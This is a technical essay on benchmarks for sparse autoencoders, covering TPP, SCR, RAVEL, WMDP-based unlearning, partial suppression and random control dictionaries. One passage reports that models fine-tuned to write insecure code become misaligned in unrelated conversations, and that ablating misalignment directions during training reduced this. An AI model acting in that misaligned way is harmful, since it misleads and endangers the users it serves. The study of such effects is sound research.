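| Latents zeroed per class | Biographies: intended drop | Biographies: other drops | Biographies: TPP | Reviews: intended drop | Reviews: other drops | Reviews: TPP |
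|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.027 | 0.152 | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.340 | 0.079 | 0.261 | 0.084 | 0.010 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.404 | 0.130 | 0.274 | 0.145 | 0.016 | 0.129 |
| 20 | 0.441 | 0.193 | 0.247 | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.189 |
| 50 | 0.460 | 0.272 | 0.188 | 0.348 | 0.034 | 0.315 |
| 100 | 0.462 | 0.312 | 0.150 | 0.410 | 0.040 | 0.371 |
| 500 | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.090 | 0.431 | 0.057 | 0.374 |

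On the biographies, zeroing 20 latents per class does nearly all the intended damage. This damage is close to the maximum, because a near-perfect probe that falls to chance loses about 0.5 if half the test texts belong to its class. Zeroing more latents mainly damages the other probes, and the score falls by almost two thirds between N = 20 and N = 500. On the reviews, zeroing 20 latents does less than half the damage of zeroing 500, and the score is still rising at N = 100.

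The SAE therefore looks better at separating professions than product categories at N = 20, but much worse at N = 50. The benchmark's headline score averages the two datasets, so it rises only from 0.218 at N = 20 to 0.260 at N = 100, despite a large fall on one dataset and a larger gain on the other.

This is a single SAE, and the benchmark is meant to compare many. Karvonen and colleagues report that the differences between SAE designs stayed consistent for N from 5 to 50 and became inconsistent only at 500. A score could easily describe one dictionary poorly and still rank several designs in a stable order.

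### Why a score might be low

The simplest reason for a low score is that the tester removed too few latents. For one product category in the Hugging Face file, zeroing two latents had no effect on the intended probe and gave a score of −0.002. Zeroing 20 latents gave 0.071, and zeroing 100 gave 0.331. The dictionary did separate this category from the others, but represented it with far more latents than a person would want to read. Larger dictionaries may be more prone to this. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google, Karvonen and colleagues found that TPP got worse as dictionary size grew from about 16,000 latents to a million.

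A score can also be low because the classes share latents. The two averages usually distinguish these cases, because both drops are small when the tester has removed too little and large when the classes share latents.

An SAE may not deserve a lower score for sharing latents between classes. SAEBench's product categories include electronics as well as cell phones and accessories, and reviews in both must often mention batteries and chargers. A single latent for batteries represents these reviews correctly, but zeroing it will damage both probes. An SAE with separate latents for phone batteries and other batteries would score higher, even if the language model represents all batteries the same way. Karvonen and colleagues chose related classes deliberately, and they acknowledge that their metrics rest on human ideas about what an SAE should learn, which may not match the model's own representations.

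I wouldn't want to lean on that excuse too heavily, and the Hugging Face results give a reason for caution.

Ablating 10 latents per profession does about as much intended damage as ablating 100 per product category, with drops of 0.404 and 0.410. The side effects average 0.130 for the professions and 0.040 for the products, so overlap between neighbouring product categories evidently did little to lower this SAE's score.

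The larger side effects on the biographies may come from badly placed probe cut-offs rather than from a loss of information about the other professions. Suppose a latent fires on most accounts of a person's career, and slightly more on accountants'. Zeroing it shifts the output of several probes on nearly every text, which puts some texts on the wrong side of the original cut-offs. Something similar probably happened when Marks and colleagues ran SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B, where retraining the probe restored nearly all the lost accuracy. TPP doesn't retrain the probes, so it counts a badly placed cut-off the same way as a real loss of information.

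TPP also doesn't measure damage to anything outside the chosen classes. If zeroing the dentist latents also removed gender, sentiment or verb tense, the score would stay the same as long as the other professions' probes still worked.

Differences between scores can also be hard to interpret. Gupte and colleagues compared SAEs for language models trained on their own output with SAEs for matched models trained on real text. On Pythia-160M, SCR was worse for the self-trained models at most values of N, but the difference in TPP was near zero or changed sign. TPP may have failed to detect a real deterioration, or the intended drops and the side effects may have shrunk together.

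### An untrained dictionary that does well

The random SAE that scored relatively well on TPP without a judge had learned nothing, so it can't have isolated any profession. Karvonen and colleagues attribute its score to density, with about 9,000 latents active at a time. Their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 18,432 latents, eight times the model's 2,304 dimensions, so about half of the random SAE's latents were active. We would expect this from random templates, whose dot product with an activation is positive about half the time.

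A rough calculation shows how density could produce a good score. A random direction in this space typically has a cosine of about 1/48, or 0.02, with a probe's weights. But the tester picks the best-aligned latents, and the 50 best-aligned of 18,432 random directions have an average cosine of about 0.064. If each contributes an amount h to the activation, zeroing all 50 moves it by 50 × 0.064h = 3.2h along the targeted probe. Along a probe perpendicular to that one, the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving about √50 × h/48 ≈ 0.15h. The ablation therefore affects the targeted probe about 20 times as strongly as the other, purely because of how the tester chose the latents.

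The ratio is only illustrative, because the real procedure also accounts for differences in activation and the probes for different professions aren't exactly perpendicular. But it shows why density matters. In a random dictionary of the same size with an L0 of 50, on average only 0.14 of the 50 chosen latents would be active on a token, so zeroing them would do very little.

The judge guards against this because the feature cards of random latents seldom match a profession. SAEBench has no judge, so sparsity is its main protection. Chanin found that TPP falls during training when N is 50 or more, which is another reason to doubt that a high score requires a well-trained dictionary.

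Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B and on a copy with its initial random weights, and the SAEs for the random copy got higher TPP scores. They warn against reading this as a fault in the metric, because probes on the random copy start from a much lower accuracy and TPP was designed to compare SAEs on the same model. The warning is fair, but a low starting accuracy doesn't by itself explain a higher score. A weak probe has less accuracy to lose, although the texts it classifies may also lie closer to the cut-off, where a small change can misclassify them.

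### The preference for a high L0

Among trained SAEs, too, denser ones score higher on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs with an L0 from 20 to 1,000 in SAEBench and were surprised to find that TPP scores were highest at values above 400, well outside the usual range of 20 to 200. The pattern was weaker on RAVEL, the test that edits facts about people and cities.

They hypothesize that a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in each active latent. With only 20 active latents per token, an SAE might use one for "dentist with a private practice" instead of separate latents for dentistry and private practice. Zeroing that latent would also remove information about private practice, which helps to identify attorneys. An SAE with 400 active latents has less need for such combinations.

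This explanation is plausible, but it should also apply to SCR, which likewise depends on keeping concepts in separate latents. SCR showed no such pattern, and in the 2024 experiments it peaked at an L0 between 20 and 100. The selection effect in the random dictionary fits this difference better. A dense SAE has many active latents that happen to point along the targeted probe, and removing them lowers that probe's accuracy. TPP requires only that drop, provided the other probes stay accurate. SCR requires the ablation to raise the probe's accuracy on the intended label, which an indiscriminate push along one direction is much less likely to do. Both mechanisms may contribute, and the published scores aren't enough to separate their effects.

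A difference in TPP between two SAE designs means little unless their L0 is similar. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs of each design, with L0s between 20 and 200, and comparing the designs across that range. Tuning an SAE only for the highest TPP would probably push its L0 well above 200.

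## Testing erasure in what the model itself does

SCR and TPP measure how an ablation affects a probe, which may be unrelated to how it affects the language model's behavior. Other tests run the model on the edited activations and check its answers.

Probe tests and output tests can rank SAEs differently. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports the effect of training SAEs from the SAEBench suite on another 15 million tokens. The TopK SAEs improved on SCR and TPP but got worse on RAVEL and unlearning, the two SAEBench tests that measure the model's own answers. The changes were small and inconsistent, so they don't discredit either kind of test, but someone who chose an SAE by its probe scores alone might have picked the wrong one for editing a model.

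### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL measures whether an edit can change one fact that a model gives about something while leaving its other facts alone. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, collected five kinds of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), each with at least four attributes. Some of the same researchers had tested GPT-4's neuron labels the year before. For cities, the test works like this:

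1. Run the model on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and save the values of the chosen latents at the city's name.
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but give those latents their Tokyo values at the word "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model answers "Asia".
3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". This time the edit succeeds if the model still answers "French".

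The Cause score is the share of successes on the attribute that should change. The Isolation score is the share of successes on the attributes that should stay the same, and the final score is their average:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Isolation)

Because the final score averages Cause and Isolation, an edit that does nothing scores about 50%. It gets about 0 on Cause and 1 on Isolation, since Huang and colleagues generally keep only prompts that the model answers correctly before the edit. The final score is slightly higher if two entities happen to share a value. Completely swapping Paris for Tokyo would also score about 50%, with a perfect Cause score and an Isolation score near zero.

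In the first result for SAEs, on Meta's Llama2-7B, the SAE scored 48.6% on entities that were new to the method and 46.8% on new prompts, no better than leaving the model alone. Swapping the whole activation scored 40.5% and 39.5%. The best method, multi-task distributed alignment search, scored 60.1% and 65.6%. It learns the directions to swap from examples of the desired answers.

The SAE had two disadvantages. Huang and colleagues chose its latents with a linear classifier for each attribute, which selected latents for how well they predicted the attribute rather than for whether they changed the model's answers. They also passed the activation through the SAE, whose reconstruction errors could disturb facts that the edit should have left alone.

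Karvonen and colleagues changed the selection step for SAEBench. They train a mask that decides, for each latent, whether to copy its value from Tokyo to Paris. They train it on 7,000 examples, half of which reward the intended change and half of which reward keeping other attributes the same, and score it on a separate 3,000. The test covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. It takes about 45 minutes per SAE, compared with two for TPP.

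Scores under this version are clearly above 0.50. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), SAEs on rescaled activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.717 over five training runs, with 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Isolation. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores between 0.61 and 0.66 for much denser SAEs (L0 of about 840 to 1,400). Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87, a rough upper limit, by training the directions along with the mask. If doing nothing scores 0.50, an SAE at 0.717 gets a little under three fifths of the way to that limit.

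An SAE can score below the limit even when its dictionary isn't at fault. The paper's example, in which Paris moves to Japan and its people still speak French, is one of the hardest cases. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were difficult to separate with all five of their supervised methods, as were latitude and longitude. Language and continent were much easier to separate. The model probably ties a city's language to its country, so an SAE that represented this faithfully would lose points.

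How separate the same facts look also depends on which layer the tester edits. For the best method on Llama2-7B, the Isolation score for a city's country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

RAVEL provides good evidence that the chosen latents affect the model's answers, which a probe score can't provide. It provides weaker evidence of erasure, because the edit supplies a new value instead of removing the old one. If Tokyo's values outweigh what remains of Paris's, the model will answer "Asia" even if some latents for Europe are still active. The test doesn't use feature cards, so a good score doesn't support their labels either.

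### Making a model fail biology questions

Unlearning tests come closer to erasure, since the model should stop answering questions that it could answer before. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, answered 44% of the 1,273 questions correctly (guessing would give 25%). To exclude lucky guesses, the team kept only the 172 questions that the model got right in all 24 orders of the four options.

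They measured side effects by testing the model's accuracy on unrelated exam questions about history, geography, computer science and human aging, filtered in the same way. They also measured how much worse the model predicted 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text.

Their main case study is latent 9163 on layer 9, which fires on text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation. One test question asks about antibiotic resistance in bats, and the latent fires mainly on the correct option, A. Farrell and colleagues fixed the latent at various values wherever it fired:

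| Value given to latent 9163 | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (zero-ablation) | A, with a probability above 0.99 |
| 0 to −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely |
| −18 to −20 | C, with a probability above 0.99 |

Zeroing the latent had no noticeable effect. Accuracy on the unrelated questions didn't fall until the latent's value went below −30, so the researchers could flip the answer without visible damage elsewhere. They conclude that negative values are necessary and that zero-ablation is ineffective, but they cite only the one latent and question in the table as evidence.

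They also tried other latents, drawn at random from those that fired on the same prompt. Some had no effect on the answer, and others changed it but had large side effects. Only the biology latents changed the answer without large side effects. This is a better control than the one for SHIFT, where most of the random latents were probably inactive on any given text. The result supports using the label "biology" to choose which latents to edit.

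A second control complicates that conclusion. Fixing a latent at a large negative value adds a large vector to the activation, which might work just by disrupting the model whenever the topic is biology. To check, Farrell and colleagues intervened only when the biology latents were active, but pushed along the decoder directions of random latents. On Gemma-2-2b-it, a newer model, unlearning got much worse and the side effects grew, so the directions mattered. On Gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked as well as the biology latents' own. For that model, the latents may have served only to detect biology in the input, which the feature card already described.

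Whether the knowledge was gone is also debatable. If it were, the model should pick at random on the bat question and get about 6 of the 24 orderings right. With latent 9163 held at a negative value, the model instead chose C with near certainty in the original order, and it failed in 19 of the 24. Across other latents and questions, the number of failures ranged from 2 to 24. Farrell and colleagues distinguish between destroying an answer and replacing it with another, and say they don't know which is easier or more desirable. In both cases the knowledge remains in the model's weights, because the method changes only activations.

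To remove more than one topic, they chose latents by how often they fired. They discarded latents that fired too often on Wikipedia text, for example on more than 1% of tokens, and from the rest took those that fired most often on biology text. Ten latents worked better than 20 or 50 when they measured damage by how well the model predicted web text. The SAE edits removed about as much knowledge as an existing fine-tuning method. They did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated exam questions, but less to its predictions of web text.

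Karvonen and colleagues turned this procedure into a SAEBench score, which rises as accuracy on the biology questions falls, provided that general knowledge survives. But a test of unlearning only makes sense on questions the model can already answer, and Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the available question sets. The dense SAEs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* scored between 0.002 and 0.034, near the bottom of the scale, where small differences are unlikely to mean much.

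### Why steering doesn't test whether a label is complete

Setting a latent to a negative value is a form of steering, in which the tester pushes the activation along a chosen direction. If a latent has the value h and the tester sets it to −c, the activation changes by

−(h + c) × decoder direction

Zero-ablation is the case in which c is 0. The strongest activation of latent 9163 that Farrell and colleagues recorded on the biology questions was 10.88. Setting the latent to −20 at that point changes its activation by 30.88. Only 10.88 of this change, or 35%, removes what the latent had added, and the rest pushes in the opposite direction. An SAE with ReLU can never produce a negative latent activation by itself.

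Suppose a model represents biology with 20 latents, each adding 1 along the same direction, and answers a question correctly as long as the total is above zero. Zeroing one latent leaves a total of 19, so the answer doesn't change. Setting that latent to −20 makes the total −1, so the answer flips even though the other 19 latents are still active. Someone who saw only the second result might call it "the biology latent", although it contributes only 5% of the concept. Karvonen and colleagues chose zero-ablation for SCR and TPP for this reason.

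Steering supports the claim that a latent's direction can change the model's behaviour in the way the latent's label suggests. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model, but it isn't evidence that the latent contains all or even most of the concept.

A failed zero-ablation is harder to interpret than failed steering. The label may be wrong, or it may correctly describe when the latent fires but not what the model uses. Other latents may carry the same information, as in the example, or part of it may be in the SAE's reconstruction error. The model may also recover the concept in later layers from tokens where the latent never fired.

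Zeroing larger and larger groups of biology latents would help tell these apart. If zeroing 50 of them changed the answer but zeroing one did not, and zeroing 50 random latents that fired on the same prompt had no such effect, then the concept was spread across many latents and the labels were at least partly right.

### Suppressing part of an activation

Zeroing a latent removes its activation on every input. If a latent fires at around 4 on sports news and around 1 on business news, zeroing it to remove sports also removes whatever it contributes to business. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) asked whether a gentler edit could use this difference in activation.

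They first measured how much concepts share units (neurons or latents) in Gemma-2-2B and in two sizes of Gemma Scope SAE. For each part of speech, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. All four parts of speech shared about 38% of the listed neurons in the original model and about 18% of the listed latents in the 16,000-latent SAE. The larger SAE, with 65,000 latents, had less overlap on all five datasets.

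Overlap counts a latent as shared even if it fires at quite different strengths for different concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of activation values. For each unit and k concepts, they calculate

separability = √(JSD / log₂ k)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the separate ones. The result is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. Averaged over units, the scores were:

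| Dataset | Neurons | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The direction of this result is believable, but its size may be partly due to a rule in the calculation that automatically gives a score of 1 to any unit that fires on only one concept. A latent that fires on only a few texts can meet that condition by chance, and large sparse dictionaries contain many such latents.

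The new editing method, attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP), uses the same distributions. For each activation value x, it calculates the probability that the value came from the target concept, treating all concepts as equally likely beforehand:

p = density of x under the target concept / sum of the densities of x under all concepts

APP then multiplies the activation by 1 − p. Suppose a latent has the value 4, and the densities at 4 are 0.30 for sports and 0.10 for the other topics together. Then p is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, and the edit reduces the value from 4 to 1. If the value is instead 1, where the densities are 0.05 and 0.45, p is 0.10 and the edit reduces the value to 0.9. APP leaves a value unchanged if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target concept's average, because the density estimates are unreliable there.

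The comparison is with full masking, which zeroes the units that are most active for the target concept. The test measures the model's own accuracy in naming the right class and the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. These results are for the SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 93, with drops in percentage points:

| Dataset | APP: target drop | APP: other drop | APP: perplexity rise | Full: target drop | Full: other drop | Full: perplexity rise |
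|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 58.1 | 27.8 | 0.34 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 1.71 |
| News topics | 62.4 | 2.2 | 0.23 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 4.76 |
| Emotions | 26.8 | 3.6 | 0.08 | 41.5 | 29.5 | 5.46 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 41.1 | 1.2 | 0.11 | 41.3 | 13.8 | 3.89 |
| Named entities | 54.1 | 3.3 | 0.16 | 55.3 | 17.1 | 3.05 |

On parts of speech, full masking damaged the target and the other classes equally, so it wasn't selective. APP did less damage to the target and far less to the other classes. Editing SAE latents instead of the model's neurons also helped partial suppression (APP) more than zeroing (full masking). APP was more selective on SAE latents in 38 of 40 comparisons, while full masking was more selective on them in only 19 of 40.

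This isn't conclusive evidence against zeroing. Full masking chose units by their average activation alone, and its cut-off appears to include 20% or 30% of them on Gemma-2-2B. SCR and TPP, by contrast, zero a few dozen latents chosen for their effect on a probe. Some of the damage in the table must come from zeroing so many latents shared between classes.

The perplexity results also depend on the SAE and the model. On Gemma-2-2B, APP raised perplexity less when applied through the SAE in the table than when applied to neurons on four of the five datasets. With the three other SAEs tested, it usually raised perplexity more than on neurons. On a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the SAE edits were more selective on four of the five datasets, but they raised perplexity by 1.3 to 7.1, compared with 0.03 to 0.27 for the neuron edits. Part of the SAE increase may come from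 replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, before any suppression. The tables show a single run, though Fereidouni and colleagues say that repeated runs on selected datasets gave identical outcomes.

The location of the edit limits what we can conclude about concepts from these numbers. Fereidouni and colleagues edit the activation after the last layer, just before the model turns it into scores for the next token, and only at the position where the model names the class. The model does almost no computation after the edit, so the setup resembles a probe test with the model's own output weights as the probe. A latent at that point may represent "about to write the word Sports" rather than the topic of the article. Suppressing it would then stop the model from giving the answer without removing its representation of the topic.

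APP also works better for erasing concepts than for testing labels. It needs labelled examples of every concept to estimate the densities that determine how much of each activation to remove. A latent that fires on several topics can do well as long as it fires at different strengths for each. Success therefore shows that the information is separable given labelled data, but not that a latent represents only the concept named on its card.

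### Ablating latents while the model learns

The tests so far edit a finished model. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues instead ablate unwanted latents during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task. Like SHIFT, their method aims to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appears in every training example.

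One of their tasks again involves gender and professions. The model must complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, but in the training data that pronoun also always matches a stereotype about the profession. The test data reverse the stereotype, so a model that relies on it will answer wrongly. In the other task, the model sees two multiple-choice questions and must learn to answer one and ignore the other. Ordinary fine-tuning led to the wrong behaviour on the gender task and on most versions of the two-question task. The researchers report that ablation significantly outperformed their baselines on both tasks.

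*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, July 2025) later gave a longer account of the method and extended it to a more serious problem. Models that learn to write insecure code can become misaligned in unrelated conversations. Ablating the directions associated with misalignment during fine-tuning reduced this effect, and the models still learned to write insecure code.

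This version removes concepts by linear projection, which removes the activation's entire component along a direction, whichever latents contributed to it. In the nurse example, the activation was (5, 4), and latent A had the value 2 and the direction (1, 0). Zeroing latent A gives (3, 4). Projecting out its direction gives (0, 4), because this also removes what the nurse latent had added along that direction. Projection doesn't use the SAE's encoder, so its success is evidence that the direction was chosen well, but not that the latent fires at the right times.

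Fine-tuning makes the test harder in one respect, because training can strengthen the model's reliance on any usable trace of the cue that the ablation leaves, much as retraining a probe could after SHIFT. A one-off push that outweighs the remaining latents wouldn't prevent this. But good behaviour after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the cue has gone, because it only requires the intended solution to be easier to learn than whatever is left of the unwanted one. To test whether the labels in particular made the difference, one would compare the result with fine-tuning runs that ablate the same number of random latents, matched for how strongly they fire on the training data.

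### Changing the picture instead of the latent

All of these methods alter the model's internals and test whether its answers change. Klotz and colleagues instead use paired images to change the input, and look at the latents.

They made the pairs with an image-editing model and filtered them with a classifier and by hand. One set has 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in a single feature, such as the pattern on the breast. The other has 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which one picture lacks one kind of object, such as an umbrella. Up to three latents can represent an attribute, which counts as detected if any of them fires.

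The score adds up the changes in the expected direction. If an edit turns a plain breast into a spotted one, the latents for "spotted" should start firing (+1) and those for "plain" should stop (+1), so a perfect pair scores 2. In the everyday scenes, where the edits only remove objects, the maximum is 1. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero.

Erasure can expose wrong labels that ordinary matching would accept. Klotz and colleagues matched one latent to "sports ball", but its four top images all show tennis scenes, one of them without a ball. If the latent detects tennis, it should stay active when the ball is removed from a picture of a court. Larger TopK dictionaries matched the bird attributes better on ordinary pictures but responded much worse to the edits, so the better match came partly from things that tend to occur together.

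The evidence for selectivity is less convincing. Klotz and colleagues also checked the attributes that an edit shouldn't have affected, and found that the detected state changed in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for everyday scenes. They describe these rates as low, but the bird dataset has 312 attributes. If the check covers nearly all of them, changing one feature of a bird also switches about 65 unrelated detectors on or off. Imperfect edits may account for some of these changes, since a blind review rejected about 10% of the bird pairs that the classifier had passed.

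Paired inputs are a far stricter test of when a latent fires than a list of top images, but a latent can pass this test without influencing what the model does. To test for influence, Klotz and colleagues suggest as future work changing the matched latents themselves and checking whether an attribute classifier's predictions change too.

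## Control dictionaries and competing methods of erasure

A score of 0.2 on SCR or 0.7 on RAVEL is hard to interpret without knowing what a dictionary that has learned nothing would score on the same test, and how well someone could do with labelled data and no dictionary.

### Breaking a dictionary on purpose

Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and made two broken copies. In one, he shuffled the decoder, so every latent fires exactly as before but adds a direction that belongs to another latent. In the other, he replaced the learned weights with random ones and chose a threshold that gave an L0 of 124.5, almost the same as the original's 124.7. He ran six SAEBench evaluations on each version, three times each with different random seeds:

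| Evaluation | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 ± 0.010 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.694 ± 0.012 |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.744 ± 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, larger set of tasks | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.745 ± 0.003 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |
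| RAVEL | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |

Sparse probing picks the few latents (here five) that best distinguish texts with a concept from texts without it, and measures how well a probe can detect the concept from those latents alone. To save computing time, Chanin used fewer datasets and latents than SAEBench normally does. The original SAE's SCR score is 0.287 in the full version, so the scores in the table can be compared only with each other.

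Shuffling the decoder had no detectable effect on the first three scores because they depend only on when latents fire. In the earlier two-number example, latent A fires at 2 on biographies of women and has the direction (1, 0), and latent B fires at 5 on nurses and has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the two directions are swapped, A's card still shows biographies of women, and the label "women" still predicts its activations. But zeroing A now subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which is part of what identifies nurses. Only the card's list of promoted tokens would change, and that list is not used in the interpretability score. A dictionary can therefore be useless for erasure even if all its labels are accurate.

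The drop in SCR is the most convincing result in the table because SCR adds the reconstruction error back, which cancels any damage that shuffling does to the rest of the reconstruction. The score fell because zeroing ten latents no longer removed the misleading cue.

The drop on RAVEL is larger but less informative. RAVEL leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, so the model has to answer from the shuffled decoder's scrambled reconstruction. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.50, far above the 0.290 observed, so the model was probably failing questions about every attribute, whichever latents the tester swapped. The loss-recovered score should detect the same fault, and SAEBench's reconstruction tests take nine minutes per SAE, compared with 45 for RAVEL.

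The reported figures don't support Chanin's claim that TPP also passes, with a drop well outside the noise. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the three runs, the difference of 0.042 is about 2.4 standard errors. With so few runs, a conventional two-sided test would require nearly 4 for significance. The SCR difference is about 8 standard errors. TPP may well respond to shuffling, but the original SAE's score at N = 10 is so low that it has almost no room to fall.

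The random SAE did worse than the original on all six evaluations, including TPP, on which the much denser untrained SAE from 2024 had done relatively well. The advantage disappeared with an ordinary L0, which is consistent with density having caused it, although Chanin also zeroed fewer latents.

In SAEBench, the test set for each latent has 14 texts, ten random and four chosen because they activate the latent. If none of the random texts activates it, a judge who always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 0.71. The interpretability score of 0.694 for the SAE with random weights is therefore roughly what a judge would get with no information, and the original SAE scores only about 0.08 higher. Sparse probing also has a high floor, and Chanin warns that a casual user could mistake 0.744 for the score of a weak but meaningful SAE.

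These controls are a weak test, since nobody would knowingly publish an SAE with a scrambled decoder. Chanin's advice against ranking SAEs by SCR or TPP is based on other tests, so passing these controls doesn't change it.

### SAEs that are only partly random

A random half is harder to detect if the other half has been free to adapt to it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three kinds of SAE on this principle:

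- **Frozen decoder.** Every latent keeps a random direction. Training can change only when the latents fire and how strongly.
- **Frozen encoder.** Every latent keeps a random template. Training can change its threshold and its direction.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They trained these alongside ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The table gives averages over three seeds for the BatchTopK design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

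| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing as measured by RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). However, no single baseline matches them on all three. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, whose RAVEL score is only slightly better than doing nothing. The editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is noticeably worse at probing, especially with five latents.

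The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Suppose a latent starts with the random direction r, and the SAE would benefit from a direction f perpendicular to it. The rule allows the latent to move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

which has a cosine of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a very strong alignment. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within 0.8 of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation rules out a close match with the feature, but a latent can still point largely towards it. When an edit changes that latent, it moves the activation along f, plus a random part that is nearly perpendicular to most things a model needs to read.

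Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. They consider the editing scores largely stable, but the trend looks different with the fully frozen decoder from the same kind of random start added as a last row:

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Largest cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
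| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.562 |

RAVEL scores vary by 0.03 to 0.05 between seeds, so the first three rows are hard to tell apart, but the last is clearly lower. Editing works about as well as usual when the directions can move a moderate distance, and mostly stops working when they can't move at all.

The frozen encoder is a bigger problem for RAVEL. Its latents fire according to random templates, yet it scores 0.641, about two thirds of the way from the score for doing nothing to the trained SAE's score. This is probably because RAVEL trains its mask on 7,000 labelled examples, and Karvonen and colleagues describe no cap on how many latents the mask can use. With 73,728 available, the mask can probably combine latents that mean little individually into an edit that works reasonably well. SCR and TPP allow only a fixed, usually small number of latents, which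 should make this harder.

The comparison is almost uninformative at the other two locations, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The fully trained SAEs score between 0.51 and 0.53 there, barely better than leaving the model alone, so it isn't surprising that random baselines come close.

Across the three locations, two designs and five kinds of baseline, the trained SAE was significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on RAVEL and 21 of 30 on probing with one latent. The ten RAVEL comparisons without a significant difference included all six with a soft-frozen decoder. Three seeds per SAE are too few to treat a non-significant difference as evidence of equality, so saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs overstates the result for most of them. Korznikov and colleagues have better support for their claim that good scores aren't sufficient evidence of meaningful latents, and they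 present their work as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs in general.

They got the idea for the soft-frozen decoder from watching an SAE train. After 5% of training, explained variance had reached 0.80, against 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions had hardly moved. They suspect that much of an SAE's performance comes from small adjustments to its random initialization. But the directions may keep improving long after reconstruction has levelled off. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports this for SAEs trained on a small arithmetic transformer. Reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between decoders from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. An early plateau in reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has finished learning.

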